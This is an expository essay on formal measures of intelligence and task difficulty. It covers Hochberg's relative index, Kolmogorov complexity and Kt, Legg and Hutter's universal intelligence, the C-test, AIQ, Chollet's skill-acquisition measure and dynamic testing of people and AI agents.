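Hochberg offers two alternative definitions of complexity, under which complexity doesn't generally cancel. The first counts only the useful information at the subgoals available to the solver, or at those it actually tackles. The historian who opened two boxes with 60 useful bits would then face a 60-bit goal. If her expected ability is 30 bits, her difficulty falls from 3.3 to 2 and her relative index from 1.5 to 0.9. If she had picked boxes with more useful information, the goal would have been more complex. The second definition counts only the complexity that the solver resolves, so a solver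 that learns nothing faces a goal with no complexity. Under both definitions, C depends on the solver, even though it was separated from Q to describe the goal independently of the solver.

Under the main definition, then, only Q represents difficulty. It can do this reasonably well when the reference is a population and the tasks differ. Suppose people gain 10 bits on average when they decipher faded station logs and 60 bits when they read printed notices. Someone who gains 30 bits from each scores 3 on the logs and 0.5 on the notices. The scores reflect the greater difficulty of the logs because they are based on how people usually perform, and calculating them doesn't require measuring the complexity of either task.

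### When the expectation is right

The relative index can also be written as the actual I divided by the expected I. Hochberg notes that the inverse of difficulty, Q ÷ C, gives the intelligence we should expect at a given level of complexity. This is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 for the novice and 0.8 for the expert. The novice's relative index is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, as before. A score that compares a system's achievement with its own baseline in this way is a *self-relative score*.

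If the estimates are perfect, the novice gains the expected 20 bits and scores 20 ÷ 20 = 1, and the expert gains the expected 80 bits and scores 80 ÷ 80 = 1. A pocket calculator that does everything its designers expected also scores 1. Hochberg does not draw this conclusion in the preprint either, but it necessarily follows from using gain ÷ Q as the measure. As estimates of what each solver can do become more accurate, the scores reflect less of the difference between solvers.

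Individual scores will still scatter around 1 because performance varies. If a novice with a Q of 20 gains 10, 15, 25 and 30 bits on four similar goals, the scores are 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. They average 1 because the novice's average gain, 20 bits, equals Q. A solver's average can stay above 1 over many goals only if Q is too low, which could happen because the original estimate was wrong or because the solver has since improved. Once we raise Q to match, the average returns to 1.

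The novice's score of 2.5 might reflect a lucky day, or the 20 bits might come from a test taken before a summer of practice. If the novice now regularly gains 50 bits from such goals, Q should be 50, and the same achievement scores 1.0, below the expert's 1.125. Even raising Q to 45 would put the expert ahead.

### Bits, ratios and squares

Hochberg describes the relative index as "both general and powerful", and adds that D, I and Q are all composed of terms in units of information. The terms do have those units, but dividing bits by bits gives a number without a unit. The historian's I is 45 bits ÷ 100 bits, or 0.45, and would be the same in bytes. Difficulty is a plain number for the same reason, provided that C and Q are both in bits.

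This makes one of his comparisons hard to interpret. He writes that high intelligence implies high performance on a difficult goal, and expresses this as C ≫ Q ≈ I, meaning that C is much larger than Q and Q is about equal to I. The first half makes sense because it compares 100 bits with 20 bits, but the second compares 20 bits with 0.5, which has no unit. In bytes, the novice's Q would be 2.5 and I would still be 0.5. In units of 40 bits, Q would also be 0.5 and the condition would hold, although nothing about the novice had changed.

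Replacing I with the number of bits gained would make the comparison legitimate. But a solver whose gain is about equal to Q has done roughly as well as expected, so its relative index is about 1, however difficult the goal. Calling this high intelligence is odd, since a calculator gets the same score.

Q could also be a fraction, the I that we expect from the solver, which is 0.2 for the novice and 0.8 for the expert. Q and I are then comparable, and C no longer cancels. The relative index becomes C × (I ÷ Q), which gives 250 bits for the novice and 112.5 for the expert. Beating expectations by the same proportion on a goal ten times as complex would now score ten times as much, which is closer to what we want from a measure of achievement on difficult goals. However, the novice still scores higher than the expert, and solvers who perform exactly as expected still tie, at 100 bits each on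 the timetable.

Hochberg's text partly supports both interpretations. He uses Q ÷ C as the expected value of I, which requires Q to be in bits. He also recommends averaging I ÷ Q over many tasks, which is a plain number only if Q is a fraction. The definition of difficulty as a pure ratio of complexity to ability fits the first interpretation better, but he would need to choose one before anyone could calculate a score.

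The version of April 2024 had a worse problem with units, because it divided by expected ability twice:

relative index (2024) = D × I ÷ Q = C × I ÷ Q²

This leaves an extra Q in the denominator, so the score is per bit. The novice scores 100 × 0.5 ÷ 400 = 0.125 and the expert scores 100 × 0.9 ÷ 6,400, or about 0.014. If we count in bytes, the same performances score 1.0 and about 0.11. The novice's score is about nine times the expert's in either unit, so we could still use the formula to rank them, but the meaning of a score of 1 depends on the unit.

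The square also penalises ability a second time. Under the 2024 formula, a solver who performs exactly as expected scores 1 ÷ Q, which is 0.05 for our novice and 0.0125 for our expert. The novice would therefore score four times as high as the expert when both perform as expected. A separate formula for benchmarked ability also squared Q, but this didn't affect the ranking because both solvers shared the same Q. The April 2025 version divides by Q only once, which removes the dependence on units as long as Q is in bits.

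### Differences instead of ratios

Hochberg also sketches a simpler score, which compares two probabilities:

score = log₂ P₁ − log₂ P₀

P₁ belongs to the system we are studying and P₀ to a reference. At a single subgoal, we can treat them as each one's chance of getting the right result. Suppose an apprentice archivist correctly reads a faded date half the time. If there are 32 equally likely dates, a random guess is right 1 time in 32, and the apprentice scores 4 bits against that reference. Against archivists who also succeed half the time, the score is 0. Against the apprentice's own record from last year, when one reading in four was correct, it is 1 bit. Against an expert who always reads the date correctly, it is −1 bit.

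Every reference has the same form in this formula, and Hochberg says that P₀ can be random noise, a benchmarked estimate or the agent's own expected ability. The score is a difference between two quantities in bits, so it is also in bits, and we can add the scores from several subgoals. He describes the score as analogous to the relative index. It is also close to optimization power, except that the formula explicitly includes the default distribution as P₀.

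It still has the other problems of a self-relative score. If the reference is the solver's own expected ability and the estimate is correct, P₁ equals P₀ and every solver scores 0, just as every solver scored 1 on the ratio. The score also still has a ceiling. An expert who normally succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 0.32 bits by becoming perfect, while a novice who normally succeeds 20% of the time can gain up to 2.32 bits.

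### Could anyone calculate it?

Hochberg means the indices as a start on formalising the concepts, and writes that they "will not be practical to estimate, particularly for biological systems". To calculate I, we would have to know how much useful information each subgoal contains and which path is best. That may be possible for an exam question with a known chain of reasoning, but nobody knows the best path from the opening position in chess. Hochberg calls the formulas "considerable oversimplifications", especially for living things. They leave out why a solver chose one subgoal over another, which alternatives it considered, and what it learned along the way.

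Q is a further obstacle because measuring it can change it. If we estimate the historian's expected ability by asking her to reconstruct a practice timetable, she will probably be better at the next one. In April 2024 he thought estimating Q for a particular agent might be impossible, and in 2025 he called it challenging. He suggests relying on an interrogator's subjective judgment, or using benchmarked ability and accepting a difficulty averaged over a population. The second suggestion is much easier to carry out, but it no longer compares individuals with their own baselines, and it reverses the result in the example of the novice and the expert.

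After three preprint versions, the theory was published in the journal *BioSystems* as *An Information Framework of Intelligence* (Hochberg, 2025). It is now called the Information Framework of Intelligence, and it gives a central place to the "intelligence niche", a concept from ecology that the preprint describes as the range of environments, capacities and goals relevant to a system. In the journal abstract, Hochberg writes that intelligence can be expressed relative to goal complexity, to goal difficulty, or to "an arbitrary reference such as a benchmark". The 2025 preprint had treated a benchmark as one possible standard for difficulty, so listing it separately makes the choice of reference a little clearer.

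The framework has had little visible discussion. Sciety, a website that gathers public evaluations of preprints, lists successive versions of Hochberg's preprint but no reviews or comments. No published study appears to have calculated the relative index for a real person, animal or AI system.

Hochberg's claims about testing the theory have become more cautious. In April 2024 he wrote that it made testable predictions, but in the 2025 preprint he says that rigorous predictions are not yet possible and offers more speculative ones. He expects success on simple goals to depend mainly on solving, and success on complex goals to depend more on planning. He knows of no direct test of this, but he cites a 2017 experiment by Duncan and colleagues in which an examiner split complex problems into parts for the participants. With that part of the planning done for them, people of different abilities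 performed equally well. The result fits his prediction about planning, but it doesn't test the relative index, which would also require an estimate of each person's Q and a count of the information they gained.

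## Can a goal's difficulty be defined without saying who is solving it?

Hochberg's ratio C ÷ Q needs a value for C that stays the same whoever attempts the goal, but C as he defines it can rarely be calculated. Computer science has a more exact candidate definition, based on the length of computer programs.

### Program length and running time

Take two strings of a million digits each. The first is "37" repeated half a million times, and the second comes from a lottery machine. A one-line program prints the first. The second has no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints it must more or less contain it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, or its algorithmic complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

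K(x) = length of the shortest program that makes U print x

U is the *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs. (This K is unrelated to the K that Chis-Ciure and Levin calculated for amoebas.) Most strings resemble the lottery digits, because there are too few short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one in 1,000 bit strings of a given length has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

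Nobody can calculate K in general. Finding a program that prints x shows that K is no larger than that program's length, but a shorter one may exist, and some candidates run forever.

For measuring difficulty, it is a worse problem that K ignores running time. Suppose a computer has to open a combination lock and can test as many combinations as it likes. A program that tries them all in turn is about as long for a lock with a thousand combinations as for a lock with a billion. Judged by length alone, the two locks are almost equally complex, although the second may take a million times as long to open. The computer scientist Leonid Levin (not the biologist who worked on the amoebas) proposed a measure that adds the time:

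Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time)

Doubling the running time now counts as much as adding one bit to the program. Trying every combination adds at most 10 bits for the small lock and 30 for the large one. A program that contains the right combination doesn't need to search, but storing the combination takes the same 10 or 30 bits.

Kt's weighting of program length against running time comes from Levin's *universal search*, a method for problems whose answers we can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A 10-bit program therefore gets about one step in 1,024. If it needs 1,024 steps to finish, the whole search takes about 2²⁰ steps, which has a base-2 logarithm of 20. A 15-bit program that finishes in 8 steps would end the search after about 2¹⁸ steps. If these are the only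 two programs that work, Kt is the smaller logarithm, 18.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, values Kt mainly for this link with search effort. The link also shows that Kt isn't fully independent of the solver, because it measures the effort of one particular solver that can check answers and search indefinitely but knows nothing about the problem in advance.

### Universal intelligence

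The best-known measure built on program length doesn't use program length to measure difficulty. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to compare any two systems, from a fly to a learning algorithm, without the reference group that an IQ score needs. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) describes intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns that description into a formula.

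An *environment* here is anything the agent can interact with, such as a maze or a game of chess. The agent sends it actions and receives observations and rewards, and the total reward is never more than 1. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add up the agent's expected reward V in every environment that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

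K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, which is 128 times the 1/1,024 weight of an environment of complexity 10. Perfect scores in a hundred different environments of complexity 10 would add about 0.098 in total, less than the 0.125 from a perfect score in the one environment of complexity 3.

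Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which the formula weights most heavily. Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score, because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would score higher.

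This weighting tends to give hard goals less weight. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, observed that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas here the programs are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. He also noted that the formula can't simply give them more, because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

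The bias towards simple environments is less extreme than the factor of 128 suggests, because there are more long programs than short ones. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, added up the weight of all environments at each level of complexity. This total halves with every extra bit under one way of marking where a program ends, but falls by only about 6% under another. How much weight hard environments get in total therefore depends on this detail of the programming language, though easier ones still get more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed giving complex environments more weight and using a test that adapts to the level of whoever is taking it.

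Legg and Hutter knew that their complexity measure, K, didn't measure difficulty. They describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent would find it nearly impossible to predict what happens next, but it could do nothing and still get a perfect score. They suggest calling a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, which they consider a very natural definition. They still weighted environments by complexity, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's model of its environment and not to its plan for getting rewards.

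### The C-test

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the C-test, which defines an item's difficulty as its complexity. Its items are letter series like those in ordinary IQ tests. The designers generated the series with programs for a very simple computer, then used the shortest program they found for each one to calculate its Kt, a measure of complexity. This gave them each item's difficulty before anyone had tried it, without counting how many people failed.

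The series a, d, g, j, … has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two patterns, one moving backwards one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

A generated series must also have one defensible answer, a requirement Hernández-Orallo calls *unquestionability*. The series a, b, b, c, c fails it. If the rule is one a, two b's, three c's, the next letter is c. If the rule is one a and then each later letter twice, the next letter is d. The two rules have programs of similar length, so the designers would reject the item or show more letters. In an accepted item, every program about as short as the best one gives the same answer.

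Scoring uses the share of items the solver gets right at each level of difficulty h:

score = sum over levels of h^e × share correct at level h

The exponent e sets how much extra credit harder levels get. Suppose difficulty runs from level 1 to level 10. Anna answers every item correctly through level 6 and none above it, while Ben gets half the items right at every level. With e = 0, all levels count equally and Anna wins by 6 to 5. With e = 1, each level counts in proportion to its difficulty, and Ben wins by 27.5 to 21. Kt gives the difficulty of the items, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a few successes on hard items against reliability on easy ones.

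In early trials, people did worse as Kt rose, and few answered correctly from about level 8 upwards. Their results also correlated with scores on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo calls these results preliminary, but they count in favour of Kt because Kt, calculated without any human data, predicted which items people would find hard. This evidence covers only one kind of puzzle, which psychologists were already using because it distinguishes well between people.

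Legg and Hutter considered the C-test the only formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test by 2007. Their main criticism was that the solver only watches a series and never acts on anything. They saw universal intelligence as an extension of the C-test to active environments.

Hernández-Orallo disagrees and argues that a proper extension of the C-test should base difficulty on the complexity of the solution rather than the task. In the C-test's letter series, the two are equal because the program that generates the letters is also what the solver must discover. They can differ once the solver can act, as in the environment that gives the maximum reward for doing nothing.

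### Difficulty as the search for an acceptable solution

His later definition applies Kt to what the solver does. A *policy* is a complete rule for acting, such as "keep your left hand on the wall" in a maze. A policy is acceptable if it performs well enough, and the difficulty of the task comes from the cheapest acceptable policy:

difficulty = the smallest value of (length of an acceptable policy + log₂ of the steps it takes)

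Two mazes with equally elaborate plans can differ in difficulty in a way that a measure of the mazes themselves would not capture. Suppose the left-hand rule works in one maze, and the rule takes 12 bits to write down and 64 steps to carry out. The difficulty of that maze is 12 + log₂ 64 = 18 bits. If the only way out of the other maze is a list of turns that takes 40 bits to write down and also takes 64 steps to carry out, its difficulty is 40 + log₂ 64 = 46 bits.

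"Acceptable" has to be defined with a number. A simple rule of wandering might be enough to get out of the second maze within an hour, while getting out by the shortest route requires the whole list. Similarly, beating a beginner at chess and beating the world champion are different goals with different difficulties. A goal therefore has no difficulty until someone has set the standard for success, though its difficulty still doesn't depend on the solver.

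The difficulty of a task does not determine the difficulty of each question within it. A policy for continuing letter series has the same length whichever series it is given, but aaaaaaa looks much easier to continue than aacaeag. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) offers several ways to score the difficulty of individual questions, including one based on the steps a Levin-style search would need, but does not recommend any of them as definitive for every task.

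### What changes with the reference machine

Every quantity so far, from K to the length of a policy, depends on the machine that runs the programs. If the machine has a built-in instruction for "next letter but two", a very short program can produce a, d, g, j. If its memory contains the lottery digits, a short program can produce those too.

The standard defence is a theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if we first give it a translation program, so switching from one machine to another never raises an object's complexity by more than the length of that translator. The translator is the same for every object. Legg and Hutter conclude that K is nearly independent of the machine, and expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. (Kt needs the further assumption that the machines can imitate each other without slowing down too much.)

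Under the theorem, if one file has a complexity of a million bits and another of two million, a translator of a few hundred bits can't reverse their order. But the C-test examples differ by only a few bits. If the translator takes 200 bits, the theorem allows each item's complexity to change by up to 200 bits, and by different amounts, so it doesn't guarantee which item is harder. Legg and Hutter point out that the unquestionability rule helps, because an answer that is far simpler than its rivals is likely to remain the simplest on another machine. However, the rule does more to keep the correct answers the same across machines than to keep the difficulty ratings the same.

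For universal intelligence the constant matters more, because it is in an exponent. Hibbard proved that for any environment, we can design a reference machine on which that environment decides almost the entire score. To make chess decide the score, for example, we can build a machine on which the one-digit program "1" runs chess. Programs that start with one to ten zeros and then a 1 do nothing. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary machine would.

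This machine can still run every environment, but chess now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2, and all other environments have a combined weight of less than 1/1000. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter had ranked near the bottom, scores at least 0.45 if it earns an expected reward of 0.9 at chess. A system that earns 0.6 at chess and is perfect at everything else scores just over 0.3.

This construction is consistent with the theorem. It makes each of the other environments at most 11 bits more complex, but complexity is in the exponent, so an increase of 11 bits divides an environment's weight by 2,048. Hernández-Orallo makes the same complaint more generally, saying that the choice of machine can yield "virtually any performance measure".

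Even the theoretical agent AIXI, which maximises universal intelligence by construction, could score lower than another agent, depending on which reference machine defines simplicity. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first moves and gives no reward for them, while rewarding another agent in full. On a machine that makes this environment simple enough, the other agent could get the higher score.

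A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and suggested allowing only very simple machines. They knew of no elegant solution, but expected the choice to matter little for agents that cope with a wide range of environments. That expectation is probably right for most natural machines, but deciding which machines are natural takes a judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

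Giving environments equal weight doesn't avoid the choice either. Hibbard considered a finite collection of environments that never return to an earlier state, gave equal weight to all those of the same size, and proved that every agent gets the same score. Learning is useless in such a collection because every possible reward follows any given history equally often. A measure can distinguish a good learner from a bad one only if it favours environments in which the past helps predict the future. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length, so that the collection would resemble the physical world and no single environment could dominate.

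A goal's difficulty can be defined without referring to the person or system taking the test, but the definition must refer to some machine. That machine's built-in instructions act as knowledge that every solver is assumed to have.

### A language model as the reference machine

In his 2026 preprint, Hernández-Orallo accepts this and chooses a machine with a great deal of knowledge. The original C-test used a bare computer that starts with the alphabet and little else. On that machine, the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro has no short program, because any program has to spell out the names. For a large language model, the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program for the same series.

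He replaces program length with the improbability of such a phrase according to the model. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and it adds fewer if the visible part of the series already suggests it. He then adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) used to work out the answer. A 30-bit phrase that takes 1,024 tokens to work out has a Kt of 40. The examiner starts from the rule and generates the series, so it can produce items with known answers that no existing system can solve. This makes the method attractive, because a test calibrated on people or current models can't rate an item that all of them fail.

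Twelve language models took the first version of the test, with a fairly small model as the reference machine. The rank correlation between an item's Kt and how well the models did on it was −0.79, where −1 would mean that performance fell in exactly the order Kt predicted. That is a strong result for a number calculated in advance, but we would also expect it if the reference machine and the models tested had learned from much the same human writing, so it doesn't show that the ratings would hold for a solver with a different background.

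*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, instead proposes a "human-agnostic" test of advanced AI based on algorithmic complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, it uses mostly binary sequences to keep cultural knowledge out. He objects that the test doesn't exclude sequences with rival continuations, and that language models asked for the pattern mostly reply with the equivalent of "print the sequence". Even without cultural knowledge, the test still depends on a reference machine, though one with very little knowledge built in rather than a lot.

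### Complex tasks and difficult tasks

Psychologists also separate a task's complexity from its difficulty for a person. Complexity concerns the task's demands, such as how many pieces of information someone has to keep in mind and how those pieces depend on one another. Naming the capital of Burkina Faso takes a single step, but most people in Britain would probably fail. Recognising a friend in a crowd takes a great deal of processing, which we do without noticing.

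A task's difficulty can change even when its demands stay the same. Practice makes long division easier for a child without removing any of its steps. Allowing pencil and paper also makes it easier, but it does so by reducing a demand of the task, which is how much the child must remember.

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whom Legg and Hutter quote, describes general intelligence as "the ability to deal with cognitive complexity". If that is right, more complex items should usually be harder, as they were in the C-test. But this holds only among people who share the relevant knowledge. The item a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9 for everyone, but it is far harder than that rating suggests for someone who reads only Greek. If that person answers wrongly, we can't tell from Kt whether the cause was weak reasoning or an unfamiliar alphabet.

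### The Artificial Intelligence Quotient

Most AI tests don't calculate the complexity of their tasks. They average a system's results over a collection of tasks, so ten near-copies of an easy task count for more than one hard task of a different kind. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, try to correct this by measuring how complex the tasks are and how similar they are to each other.

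They define a task's complexity by the smallest policy that reaches each level of performance. This is close to Hernández-Orallo's idea, but it leaves out running time and doesn't set a single threshold for success. Since nobody can find the smallest policy, they train many randomly built neural networks, divide the performance range into thirty steps, and record the smallest network that reaches each step. The task's complexity is the area under the resulting curve, so a task is complex if even modest results need a large network.

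Training a network on mixtures of two tasks gives a way to compare them. If the network scores 0.9 on one task and 0.7 on the other, it should score about 0.8 on a half-and-half mixture if the tasks are related. A score of 0.6 would suggest that they have less in common. Each task is then represented as a point in a space. The task's complexity sets the point's distance from the origin, and its dissimilarity to other tasks sets the direction. Each point is scaled towards the origin according to the system's performance on that task, which is between 0 and 1. The AIQ is the volume that the resulting points enclose.

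Volumes behave differently from averages. Suppose two unrelated tasks have complexities of 4 and 3 and lie at right angles, so that the full triangle has an area of 6. A system that scores 0.5 on both tasks has an AIQ of 1.5. A system that scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second has the same average, but its AIQ is zero because its triangle collapses to a line. Adding an exact duplicate of a task doesn't change the AIQ, because its point coincides with the original's.

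The complexity measure mostly gave sensible results. Among four image-recognition tasks and a simple balancing game called CartPole, sorting pictures into 100 categories scored as the most complex and CartPole as the least. Repeating the same images of handwritten digits several times did not change the complexity, but a count of the information in the images rose with every copy. Increasing gravity in CartPole, which makes balancing harder, raised the complexity but tended to lower the information count. These results support measuring what a solution requires instead of the size of the task.

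There is less evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. When Pereyda and Holder removed units from neural networks, AIQ generally fell, but so did the plain average. In a three-dimensional version of CartPole, single-layer networks had an AIQ of almost zero despite much better averages. Pereyda and Holder interpret this as success on tasks that were trivial or too similar. They also compared agents from four other institutions with their own baseline agent on three variants of the game. The baseline had the lowest average but moved up the ranking under AIQ. Measuring performance as a volume can change the ranking in this way because it penalises uneven results. If three equally complex tasks were at right angles, scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would give a larger volume than scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, although the second set has the higher average. Results from three versions of one game can't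 show whether the agent with more even scores is more intelligent.

Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that their dissimilarity measure depends on the agents used to calculate it, and they call finding an agent-free measure an open problem. Their complexity measure also depends on the agent, because the size of the smallest network that works varies with the kind of network. Suppose we scramble the pixels of every handwritten digit image in the same way. A network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer would learn the scrambled digits as easily as the originals. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels, would find them harder to learn, and a person couldn't read them at all.

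## What does a score against a system's own baseline tell us?

A self-relative score can use what a solver has built in, such as a network's way of reading images, as its baseline, but this is only one possible baseline. Suppose a cook makes a good soufflé. We could compare it with the number of lessons she needed, with the soufflé she made before the lessons, or with what we'd expect from anyone equally good at whisking eggs and judging an oven. The first comparison measures how efficiently she learns, the second how much she has changed, and the third whether she used the skills she has. We could estimate Hochberg's expected ability, Q, from her old soufflés or from her skill with eggs and ovens, and the two estimates may well differ.

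### Skill from little experience

François Chollet, whose work Hochberg drew on for his definition of difficulty, made the first comparison precise. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

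intelligence = average over tasks of [task value × skill threshold × expected value of (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The *skill threshold* is the score at which we call a task solved. The *task value* is how much we care about solving it, which Chollet accepts is subjective. The expected value averages over all the courses of training the system might go through. Training that doesn't reach the threshold adds nothing, so a system that succeeds only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

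The remaining terms all refer to the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system already contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training, as a proportion of the program's length. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the program that is still missing when we have both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have been perfect during training. (Chollet's wording makes it the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share that they leave unexplained.)

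In one of his examples, a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test number, −0.1, whose correct label is also "true". A longer program that stored both original numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Generalization difficulty reflects how much we'd have to add to the short rule to get a program that passes the test.

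Now suppose that the shortest program for playing a certain card game well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two learning systems start with 200 of those bits, so both have priors of 0.2, and both practise on the same ten hands. The shortest program that plays those hands perfectly, together with what the systems started with, leaves 500 bits missing, so generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first system absorbs everything useful on one pass through the hands, which is 800 bits, or an experience of 0.8. The second has to go through them many times. Information that it failed to absorb counts as new at each repetition, and its experience adds up to 2.3. If the task value and threshold are both 1, the scores are:

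first system: 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

second system: 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

The two systems now play equally well, but the first scores two and a half times as high. A third system whose programmers built in all 1,000 bits would have priors of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 however well it played. Hochberg's relative index also put a novice above a more capable expert. Chollet wants his measure to be able to rank a less skilled system above a more skilled one, because he regards skill as a product of intelligence and wants to measure the process that produces it.

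We can accept the measure without accepting that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about the definition, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. His formula leaves out computation, so a system that worked on the ten hands for a year would score the same as one that finished in a minute. He suggests that some applications may need extra terms for computing, time, energy or risk.

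### Counting what a large model started with

For a large language model, we can choose the tasks, their values and the thresholds, but we can't compute generalization difficulty, priors or experience. Computing any of these requires knowing the shortest program that solves the task, and nobody knows that program for a task like summarising a contract.

It is also unclear where such a model "starts". If we start from the untrained network, almost everything the model knows counts as experience, and we would have to work out which parts of an enormous body of training text were relevant and new. If we start from the finished model, the same knowledge counts as priors, and its only experience is what the user puts in the prompt.

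Comparing amounts of training data can't by itself show which system learns more efficiently, because the systems may start with different priors. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that developers train a modern language model on tens of trillions of words, about a million times as many as a child needs. But a child begins with expectations, shaped by evolution, about what a language can be like, so some of the child's apparent efficiency comes from these priors, though nobody knows how much.

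Chollet called it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks both can learn and at a skill level both can reach. He followed this advice in ARC, his set of grid puzzles, by listing the knowledge he assumes solvers have and giving about three examples of each puzzle. He admitted that ARC doesn't quantify generalization difficulty.

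Researchers can measure experience more directly in small models that they train themselves. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) withheld the training signal for one skill, restored it later, and recorded how much further training the model needed to reach a fixed level. Models trained on the board game Othello needed about eight updates to learn when a player must pass. Models trained on chess had picked up some skill at protecting the king before the signal returned. So researchers can't assume that a model starts from zero, even when they know exactly what they left out.

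### Testing, teaching and testing again

Psychologists have long compared a person's performance before and after teaching. An ordinary reasoning test gives no feedback and measures only what someone can do that day. *Dynamic testing* adds teaching, often between a first and a second test. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* traces the idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is roughly what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Two children who both solve 5 puzzles at first might solve 6 and 15 after the same lessons, a difference the first test could not have revealed.

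The children in *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* attended five weekly sessions. They took a general reasoning test in the first and a pre-test of analogy puzzles in the second. They spent the next two on either training or an unrelated control task, and took the post-test in the fifth. Before each analogy test, they named and copied the shapes in the puzzles so that everyone used the same words for them.

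The control task is there because people often improve simply by taking a test twice. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, average scores on a 26-item test rose from 3.65 to 6.48. Scores rose in the training group, a practice-only group and a control group, and the increases didn't differ significantly. Without the other two groups, we might have credited the training with the whole increase. However, the study had about 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from the training.

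Individual gains are also noisy because each one contains the errors of two tests. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose that two tests each have a variance of 100 (the square of the standard deviation) and a reliability of 0.9. Then 90 of the 100 is real and 10 is error. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the variance of the gains is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. As long as the errors on the two tests are independent, they contribute 10 + 10 = 20 of this, so only half the variation in gains is real. For two equally reliable tests with equal variances, the general formula is:

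reliability of gain = (reliability of each test − correlation between tests) ÷ (1 − correlation between tests)

Here, the reliability of the gains is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the real difference between people, because that difference appears in both tests, but it leaves all the error. If teaching helped some people much more than others and the correlation between the tests fell to 0.6, the reliability of the gains would rise to 0.75.

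If we assume equal variances and average the reliabilities of the two tests, the gains in the clinical study's training group have a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. In the practice group, the two tests correlated at 0.88, which is higher than their average reliability, so by the formula, none of the differences in gain are reliable. These are rough figures from small groups. Averaging over many people reduces the error, so comparisons of groups can work even when individual gains are too noisy to rank people. *Pretest-posttest designs and measurement of change* (Dimitrov and Rumrill, 2003) describes such comparisons for rehabilitation research.

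Dynamic testing is also hard to standardise because examiners have to teach as well as test. According to *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, there is some evidence that dynamic testing predicts later outcomes. It is still unclear whether knowing how much help a child needed improves on other predictions of school success.

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, ran a similar test on AI agents. The underlying models stayed fixed, but after each round of training games an agent could revise a store of notes, strategies and small programs for use in later games. The researchers then measured its performance in separate games that it couldn't learn from. They define *plasticity* as the gain divided by the cost of learning:

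plasticity = (later score − starting score) ÷ learning cost

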